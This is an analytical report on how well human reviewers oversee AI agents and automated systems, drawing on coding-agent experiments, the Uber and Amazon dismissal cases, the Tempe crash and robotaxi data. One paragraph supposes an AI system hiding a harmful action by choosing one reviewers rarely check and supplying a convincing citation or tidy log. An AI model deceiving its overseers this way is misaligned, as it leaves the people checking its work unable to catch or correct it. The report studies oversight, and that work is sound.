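An agent can hand over hours of finished work, so the person checking it has to decide where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers made the agent produce code that passed the available tests but broke a less obvious requirement. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

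Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks with a valid rating, so a supervisor would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that immediately followed one with failed tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group is tiny, but the result suggests that an agent that usually works well can quickly make its reviewer less alert.

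Better displays haven't solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. People and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a pizza order, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

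The researchers then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had followed a process that looked reasonable.

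People can still catch things that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records three real experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the recorded errors made by one group of agents. Other agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. The experiments had no comparison group, so they can't show how the agents would have done alone.

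The older findings seem to carry over fairly well. People still defer too much to wrong advice, and they do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. But most of the medical and coding experiments contained many more errors than a good system makes, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. Newer models are also better than those in several of the experiments. If their remaining mistakes are rarer and subtler, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks, so their exact percentages may not apply to a workplace.

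### Green's argument and the conditions that help

The strictest policies Green examined call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that reviewers can overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green thinks the evidence is against all three.

The authority to overrule software does little good if people overrule the wrong decisions. American judges often overrode software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in software even when its advice is wrong. People who try to weigh everything still tend to give more weight to whatever the software highlights. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

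Green also criticises official guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of genuine oversight. If software is wrong so often that people must keep correcting it, the government should improve it or stop using it. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors corrects more decisions when the software makes more mistakes, but if it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 80 are still wrong after review.

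The experiments are less bleak than Green's conclusion, though, because some reviewers do much better than others. Green acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe British child-welfare experts who also corrected bad advice from an algorithm.

Skill in the work itself seems to help. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. More senior trainees also resisted automation bias better in a small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*.

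People who dealt with a hidden coding defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This is limited evidence that extra time helps people find defects, because some of that time presumably went into fixing the defect after they had found it. A better test would randomly give some reviewers more time than others.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who rated AI outputs for accuracy. A bonus for correct ratings did not raise overall accuracy, although it may have helped with harder examples. Giving raters search results and evidence did improve accuracy compared with no assistance. This suggests that a lack of information held the raters back more than a lack of effort.

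Feedback may help too. After the first round of the coding study, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Some of that gain could have come from practice. In an experiment described by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people showed no such learning and kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

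Forming a view before seeing the AI's may also help. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they were more open to wrong suggestions that came early and with little help in interpreting them.

### What a rule could require

The experiments most strongly support checking an AI's work against independent evidence. The user who believed the agent's log of the pizza order had in effect corroborated the agent's work with its own data, which SB 947 also allows. Looking in the cart would have revealed the mistake. This supports the independent investigation that lawmakers removed from the bill, although none of the experiments tested decisions to dismiss workers.

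A rule could also require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's. In dismissal cases, though, reviewers would guess that the software had flagged every worker whose file they received. To prevent this, the employer could mix in files of workers the software had not flagged. That would also show how often reviewers recommend dismissal without the software's prompting.

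The April draft of SB 1011 called for reviewers with relevant expertise, information and time. Experiments give reasonable support for the first two, and reviewers need at least some time to use them. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, in which people and AI did better when they divided the work, gives some indirect support to rules that reserve whole tasks for people. That finding is exploratory and concerns a planned division of labour, not a ban on AI.

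Warnings and explanations look much less promising. The EU's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, mentions automation bias by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate, and they still followed it as often as others followed the fair one.

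Lawmakers could instead require employers to test their reviewers, as the researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to do. A hospital could slip known errors into a sample of triage recommendations, then count how many errors the nurses caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. It would need the second count because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. It would also need to use practice cases or correct the errors before they reached a patient.

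No AI system in these experiments tried to mislead its reviewer. Researchers planted the errors, or the systems made ordinary mistakes. A system trying to hide a harmful action could choose one that the reviewer was unlikely to check and supply a convincing citation or a tidy log. Doctors and programmers missed many errors that nobody was actively hiding, and their catch rates probably overstate how well people would detect deliberate deception.

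## Records of human reviewers in automated dismissals

Employers rarely publish how often human reviewers reject a proposed dismissal. Most of what outsiders know comes from disputes in which a worker, journalist or regulator made a company describe its process. These records are less complete than the experimental evidence, but the reviewers in them had real caseloads and worked for the company whose software they were checking.

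### Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that handles disputes over workers' right to organise, about a worker the company had fired from its Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", and that the company had fired "hundreds" of people at the warehouse. Lecher (2019) reported the letter in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*, published by The Verge, a technology news site.

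An Amazon spokesperson told The Verge that the company had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at one site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff, so the dismissals equalled about 12% of its full-time workforce. The company told Business Insider, more vaguely, that about 300 employees had "turned over" for reasons related to productivity.

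One of the system's measures was "time off task", the minutes a worker's scanner sat idle. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that a manager could stop a warning for a poor result if the worker gave a satisfactory answer, but after several warnings the system automatically ended the worker's employment. Amazon called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired people, and said supervisors could override the process.

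The lawyer and the spokesperson could both have been right, because software can produce a dismissal without a supervisor's input and still let the supervisor cancel it. That makes the supervisor a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms. It is not publicly known how often supervisors in Baltimore used that power.

SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, argues that Amazon's override was close to what California's SB 947 now requires. But under SB 947, a supervisor who could have stepped in would not be enough, because an employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the result. That person could still rely on the scanner's own data.

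If all 300 dismissals had broken such a law, at $500 each, Amazon would have owed $150,000 in penalties.

The override could also turn a supervisor into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Once a company says that supervisors can override its system, a wrongful dismissal starts to look like a supervisor's mistake, even if somebody else chose the productivity target and the scanner recorded the wrong time. There is no sign that Amazon blamed individual supervisors in Baltimore, so the case shows only how blame could shift.

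### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

A Dutch court looked much more closely at what reviewers did. Four Uber drivers had sued after the company permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that Uber had made the decisions solely by automated means, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

Uber replied that people had made the final decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes software that used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. An operational risk team in Kraków then investigated each case. Under Uber's protocols, the team was to consider facts beyond the software's information, and two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. These protocols were stricter on paper than SB 947, which lets one person corroborate the software's output.

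In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers.

The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. Uber had not explained how they influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team used a conversation with a temporarily blocked driver to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by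 Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. The court did not require Uber to show that the interview could have changed the result. A company might therefore satisfy the court with a short phone call, although even that gives a driver the chance to explain something the data leaves out.

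Ben Wagner, a researcher then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, warned about this kind of process in 2019. Wagner's term "quasi-automation" describes a system that is fully automated except that people rubber-stamp its decisions. SmarterArticles explains the danger that rules written for purely automated decisions stop applying once a person signs. The district court's ruling closely fits Wagner's warning. The appeal court closed much of this gap by looking at what the reviewers contributed instead of whether they were present.

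The ruling shows that Uber failed to demonstrate what the staff in Kraków did. This doesn't prove that they did nothing, and they may have examined some files carefully. But Uber had the records and an obvious reason to produce them, so its failure is meaningful evidence.

Judges may also need to ask what a reviewer understands. The Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), published advice on Article 22 stating that an official cannot intervene meaningfully without knowing how an automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The advice concerns government, but the same problem could arise at Uber. A reviewer who sees only the word "fraud" cannot tell whether a driver cheated or a rule wrongly flagged the driver during a road closure.

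### The right to an explanation, and the Ola ruling

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade them. This concern is reasonable, because a driver who knew the exact threshold for suspicious detours could stay just below it. The court still held that withholding everything was disproportionate. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their general weight, so that the drivers could understand and challenge those decisions.

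In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the drivers.

The Court of Appeal also ruled on 4 April 2023 in a linked case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The district court had found in 2021 that Ola made automated decisions about its drivers. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier court finding that workers were subject to such decisions under Article 22. The appeal covered Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver, and the way it allocated rides. Ola, too, pleaded trade secrets and lost on that point.

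*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes that the Court of Appeal treated as automated decisions in the Uber and Ola cases. A review rule limited to dismissals would cover none of these, although a driver who gets few rides at low prices may earn too little to continue. A 2026 collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. No court has yet ruled on this allegation.

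In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) points out that the court's 2023 rulings limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. This created an awkward incentive, because a company that adds real human review may owe the worker less information about the software, as the fourth driver discovered. Metikoš prefers the broader view of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The broader view seems better for dismissed workers, because an algorithm may have supplied most of the case against them even if a person sincerely reviewed it.

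### SCHUFA and scores that settle the outcome

In the SCHUFA case, the software and the reviewers were in different companies. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. In 2018, a person with a poor score asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA explained only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret. The person complained to the data protection authority and then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

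SCHUFA could argue that it hadn't made a decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan. The lender could say that a person had made its decision and that it didn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. If only the last step counted as the decision, the applicant might have no right to an explanation from either company.

Biber describes how Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the court, resolved this in March 2023 by asking which step determined the outcome. If lenders consistently draw strongly on a score, the score largely determines the outcome and the later human step is "purely formal", so the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The court took the same basic approach in its December 2023 ruling.

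The same reasoning could apply to work. Suppose a delivery platform buys fraud scores from an outside company and closes the accounts of 98 of every 100 couriers who score above 90. A manager signs each closure, but the score largely determines the outcome. Under SCHUFA, a court could treat the score as the decision and require the scoring company to explain it. If the manager instead cleared 40 of the 100 after talking to them, the platform would have a much better argument that a person decided. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which a score stops being decisive.

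In 2016, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to schools, and the software sent thousands to the wrong posts. The Administrative Court of Lazio held in 2019 that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions. This stricter standard would forbid some uses of software that SCHUFA only classifies as automated, but the ruling was about public administration and doesn't bind private employers.

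### The 2026 fine against Uber

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a person should have reviewed the decisions first.

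Unlike the 2023 ruling, which was about weak review, this decision was about a lack of any review. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in several kinds of deactivation. Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

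| Uber's action | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Usually brief | Fully automated (regulator, 2026) |
| Permanent deactivation for fraud | Two reviewers had to agree | Review not shown to be more than symbolic for three of four drivers (appeal court, 2023) |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never automated | Sometimes fully automated (regulator, 2026) |

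Suspended drivers lose their income from Uber immediately, and a careful review a week later may restore a driver's account but not the week's earnings. A rule that requires review only before a permanent dismissal would not address this loss. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide on suspensions as well as permanent dismissals.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom Uber temporarily suspended and the other years in the investigation. The regulator based the fine on a fraction of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, so the amount does not measure the drivers' losses.

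At $500 per violation, an employer would have to break California's SB 947 about 1.9 million times to owe as much as Uber was fined. A fine this large gives a company a strong reason to change its process, and the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations. But Uber has appealed, and courts often reduce or overturn such large fines. The French regulator received the original complaint in 2020, so the drivers waited six years for a decision that still isn't final.

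### Employers' case for their own review

In its defence, Amazon told Futurism that it never dismissed anyone without first offering support, coaching and more training. It also said that dismissals in Baltimore had fallen over the previous two years. The 300 dismissals may be the cases that remained after managers had cancelled many unfair warnings and helped many slow workers improve. Without figures for cancelled warnings, it is impossible to say whether this happened.

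Some people also doubt that a reviewer adds much when the work is easy to measure. *Amazon Fires Hundreds via Computer Algorithm. I'm Okay with That* (2019), by the human resources commentator Evil HR Lady, argues that warehouse productivity is objective. A supervisor who favors one worker over another may be less fair than an automated count of output.

Automated counts of work can be wrong. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on a two-year study of Amazon warehouses that included observing workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. It reports gaps between the work people did and the work the system recorded, which somebody had to correct by hand. The interviews are too few to establish how common these errors are, but they show that the recorded numbers are not simply objective.

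Better measurement can sometimes protect workers more than adding another reviewer. In June 2021, after sustained criticism, Amazon began averaging time off task over a longer period. This should have made one bad afternoon less likely to trigger a warning, without a manager having to notice each case.

Examples of companies' own reviews reversing a decision are hard to find. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which implies that some later check led it to restore many accounts, but it didn't say whether people or software did the checking. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the clearest reversal, a separate case in which a court ordered Uber to take drivers back. Uber had not contested the claim, so the court ruled by default and did not test the company's evidence.

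Employers also complain about the cost. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at the employers' firm Ogletree Deakins, told The Guardian that California's new laws expect companies to jump through ten hoops for each tool. For dismissals alone, the cost of careful review looks modest. Spending an hour on each of the 300 Baltimore cases would take one person seven and a half 40-hour weeks and, at $50 an hour, cost $15,000, a tenth of the hypothetical penalty.

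SB 947 also covers discipline, and reviewing warnings would take more time than reviewing dismissals. If the site issued ten warnings for every dismissal, an hour's review of each warning would add 3,000 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. A site with 2,500 workers could afford that, but a manager under pressure would probably spend five minutes on each warning.

Penalties encourage careful review only if employers expect to pay them. If the state caught one violation in 20, the average penalty would be $25 per unlawful dismissal, half the cost of an hour's review. Reinstatement orders and bad publicity would raise the expected cost, perhaps by a lot. Even so, an employer that cared only about money might reasonably take the risk.

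### Dismissals that never reach a court

The four Uber drivers and the 171 French complainants are not a random sample of people whom software flagged. They had reason to think the company was wrong, and they found a union or campaign group to help them. A driver whom a reviewer clears quickly has nothing to sue about, so good reviews rarely appear in court records. Many bad reviews are also missing from those records, because workers may not know that software was involved or may look for another job instead of suing. The cases could therefore make review look either worse or better than it usually is.

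These cases concern fairly simple systems, such as a productivity counter, a set of fraud rules and an average customer rating. That makes Uber's failure to document its reviewers' influence more worrying for anyone who hopes that similar reviewers could supervise advanced AI. But a company that expected a court to ask for evidence might have kept much better records.

Publishing how often reviewers overturn the software would help, but the figure would be easy to misread. Suppose software flags 1,000 workers for dismissal and reviewers clear 20 of them, a reversal rate of 2%. Those 20 may be the only workers the software flagged wrongly, or it may have wrongly flagged 200, of whom the reviewers missed 180. To find out which, an independent investigator would have to take a random sample of the confirmed dismissals, speak to the workers and check evidence that the software never used.

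## Records of required operators in vehicles and trains

Public records are better for transport than for automated dismissal. After a serious crash in the United States, federal investigators can examine the vehicle's data and camera footage, and companies that run automated cars must report their crashes to a national regulator. These records offer some evidence on whether an operator makes an automated vehicle safer, but the best evidence on whether operator rules delay driverless vehicles comes from comparing states with different rules.

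### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents.

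| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back its brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

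The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had sometimes encountered jaywalkers.

When the system registered the danger, the crash could have been prevented only by braking harder than its design allowed. Uber had programmed the one-second pause to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. Even after the pause, the car would not brake just to soften an impact.

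The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car.

This operator's job met all four tests for a rule: it covered the driving, the operator could take the wheel at any moment, streetlights made the woman visible, and there was just enough time to act. But the operator was not paying attention, and no rule about who sits in the car can guarantee attention.

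Uber had done little to keep its operators attentive. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, and the company decided one person could both log them and watch the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a backup.

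Uber also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The operator's presence may have made its loss easier to accept, since Uber's own design relied on a person to act when the software would not. Green's worry about false assurance applies here to engineers as much as to lawmakers.

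The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Still, naming the operator as the probable cause fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. The fit is imperfect because an operator who watches television while supervising a car has plainly failed at the job.

One crash can't show how often operators prevent collisions. Other operators presumably took over in time, but a crash report doesn't cover those cases.

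### What the railway data could show

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a minimum of two people for most American trains. The agency acknowledged that it had too little data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits, and the main accident it hoped to prevent had not yet happened.

In that accident, a lone engineer collapses and the train keeps going. A second crew member could apply the emergency brake. An alerter could also stop the train, because it sounds an alarm when the engineer stops working the controls and then brakes if nobody responds. The agency allows some one-person trains provided they have a working alerter, so for this danger it accepts a machine as part of the substitute for a person.

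The second person also does work that is harder to automate. One person can't properly secure a train with hand brakes without breaking other safety rules, and someone may need to deal with a chemical leak or clear a crossing for an ambulance. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes these tasks harder to do alone.

The agency also pointed to a rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. Most American freight trains already had two people aboard in those years, so the rise is weak evidence for requiring a second person. In Logistics Management's *Federal Railroad Administration issues final rule on train crew size safety requirements*, the railroads' trade group answered that the overall accident rate had fallen by 27% since 2000. That is also weak evidence, because neither trend compares one-person crews with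 two-person crews.

That trade group, the Association of American Railroads, has an obvious interest in smaller crews, but it can cite regulators. In 2015 the NTSB found "insufficient data" to show that a second qualified person in the cab prevents accidents, and noted that it had investigated many accidents in which both people in the cab made mistakes.

Better data would be hard to get. If a second person reduced human-error accidents by a tenth, from 1.34 to about 1.21 per million train miles, researchers would need about 1.1 billion train miles with each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need similar trains in both groups, but the one-person trains that the rule allows are mostly on small railroads with simpler operations.

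The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show the second person is useless. The rule is a precaution against rare accidents. It might also eventually produce better evidence, because railroads that get special approval for one-person crews must report on their safety every year.

### Waymo's crash rates without a driver

Robotaxis offer far more data. The most independent recent study is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compares about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places.

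Until 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes involving automated cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

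Waymo's own figures cover much more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes. The company adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. Its method builds on earlier work by its researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

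A team of sceptics reached a similar result after retracting its first report. In July 2026, the researchers, at Hunter College in New York, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but they withdrew the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). The team's leader, former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, remains a critic of self-driving cars.

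All of these studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, but an operator rule raises the question of whether a driverless car would be safer still with a supervisor. The IIHS study includes 89 Waymo crashes, 64 without a driver and 25 with one supervising, but comparing the crash rates requires the miles driven each way. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but companies don't have to report how far they drive with supervision. Waymo's supervised cars crashed less often than its driverless ones only if they drove more than about 20 million miles. Even with the exact mileage, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies tend to use operators when the software is new or the city is unfamiliar.

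Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, according to its figures, so a perfect operator could prevent at most that many. At an average of 15 mph, a million miles takes about 67,000 hours. Paying operators $30 an hour would cost $2 million, or roughly $3 million per injury crash if they prevented every one.

Real operators would prevent fewer. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and an operator can do little when another driver hits the car from behind. The calculation leaves out rare disasters, such as a software fault that affects a whole fleet, for which an operator in each car might be worth much more. But it suggests that a permanent operator in a car like Waymo's is an expensive safety measure for ordinary driving. The case for an operator is stronger in an untested system, such as the one in Tempe.

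### Driverless trucks in California and Texas

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that until April 2026, California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had long objected that the vehicles would displace workers. The ban covered even the testing of vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it was stricter than requiring a human operator. Governor Newsom had vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks.

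The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the end of the ban on 28 April. By mid-August, the department had given its first heavy-truck testing permits to the developers Aurora and Kodiak. Each truck must still have a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). The Teamsters sued on 5 August to overturn the new rules.

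Companies must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before they can apply to run a commercial service. If ten trucks each drove 500 miles a day, each phase would take 100 days. A smaller fleet could need more than a year for both.

Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025, about 15 months before California allowed the company to test with a driver. The delay looks substantial, and the industry treated California's ban as an obstacle. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive calling the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation".

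But there was little driverless trucking to delay. A couple of weeks after Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer back in the cab, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora did so, although Texas law did not require it. By the end of June 2025, Aurora had passed 20,000 driverless miles, presumably including trips with an observer who did not drive (Aurora, 2025).

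Aurora avoided the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International. In July 2026, roughly a year after the observers returned, it launched a second generation of trucks with nobody driving or observing. Paccar still had no plans to take drivers out of its own trucks, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). If a state law had required the observers, Aurora would have had to leave the state to run trucks without them.

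Cost also limited the use of the trucks. Aurora had only 25 trucks operating in late July 2026. In the second quarter, it took in $2 million in revenue and lost $270 million. Its new hardware costs half as much as the old, a reduction that Lockridge (2026) describes in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* as key to moving beyond pilot programmes.

Kodiak's experience points to technical limits. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that in September the company had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to drive long distances without a person. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak still had observers on its route between Dallas and Houston and planned to remove them by the end of the year. Texas did not require the observers,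 but Kodiak kept them because it had not finished its safety case.

The same was true across the industry. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed self-driving truck companies and research projects. California's ban can't explain failures in the many states without one.

California's ban therefore probably kept only a few driverless trucks off its roads in 2025. It would have mattered much more from 2027, because a ban has more effect once companies are ready to sell the technology. Aurora expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by the end of 2026, and the freight company Hirschbach has a preliminary agreement to buy 500 more, with deliveries starting in 2027.

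### Robotaxis in New York

New York requires an operator to be present and ready to take control while an automated vehicle is driving itself, as NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* explains. Waymo tested eight cars there with a specialist behind the wheel. It reported no collisions, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. It is hard to judge the specialists' value from this record, because if the eight cars drove 30,000 miles each, we would expect only 0.16 injury crashes at Waymo's driverless crash rate.

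In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run robotaxis outside New York City without an operator. She withdrew the plan in February, as Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported. Her spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2026) that the proposal lacked support, including in the legislature. Waymo's testing permits expired that spring.

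By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 150 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and none in New York.

| Place and vehicle | Rule on people aboard | Driverless service by July 2026 | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, heavy trucks | Full ban until April 2026, then a safety driver for the first tests | None | Long testing requirements |
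| Texas, heavy trucks | Nobody required | Part of Aurora's 25-truck fleet | Truck maker's request, cost, unfinished safety work |
| New York, robotaxis | Operator ready to take control | None | Political opposition, expired permits |
| California, robotaxis | Nobody required once a company has passed staged tests | About 150 million miles | Staged tests |

New York is the clearest example of an operator rule stopping a service that already works elsewhere. Technical limits are a weaker explanation here than they are for trucks, although New York's snow and crowded streets might have delayed Waymo anyway.

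The rule's effect is harder to separate from the politics around it. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Without the operator rule, the same groups might have blocked the cars in another way, for instance by limiting taxi licences. But the existing rule gave them an advantage, because the cars would stay blocked unless the legislature acted.

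### Whether development stopped or moved

New York's rule did not stop Waymo from developing its cars. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, according to the IIHS study, and more than 220 million more by the middle of 2026. In June 2026 it was operating in ten American cities outside New York. It might have expanded a little faster with access to New York, but it had plenty of other places to gain experience and customers.

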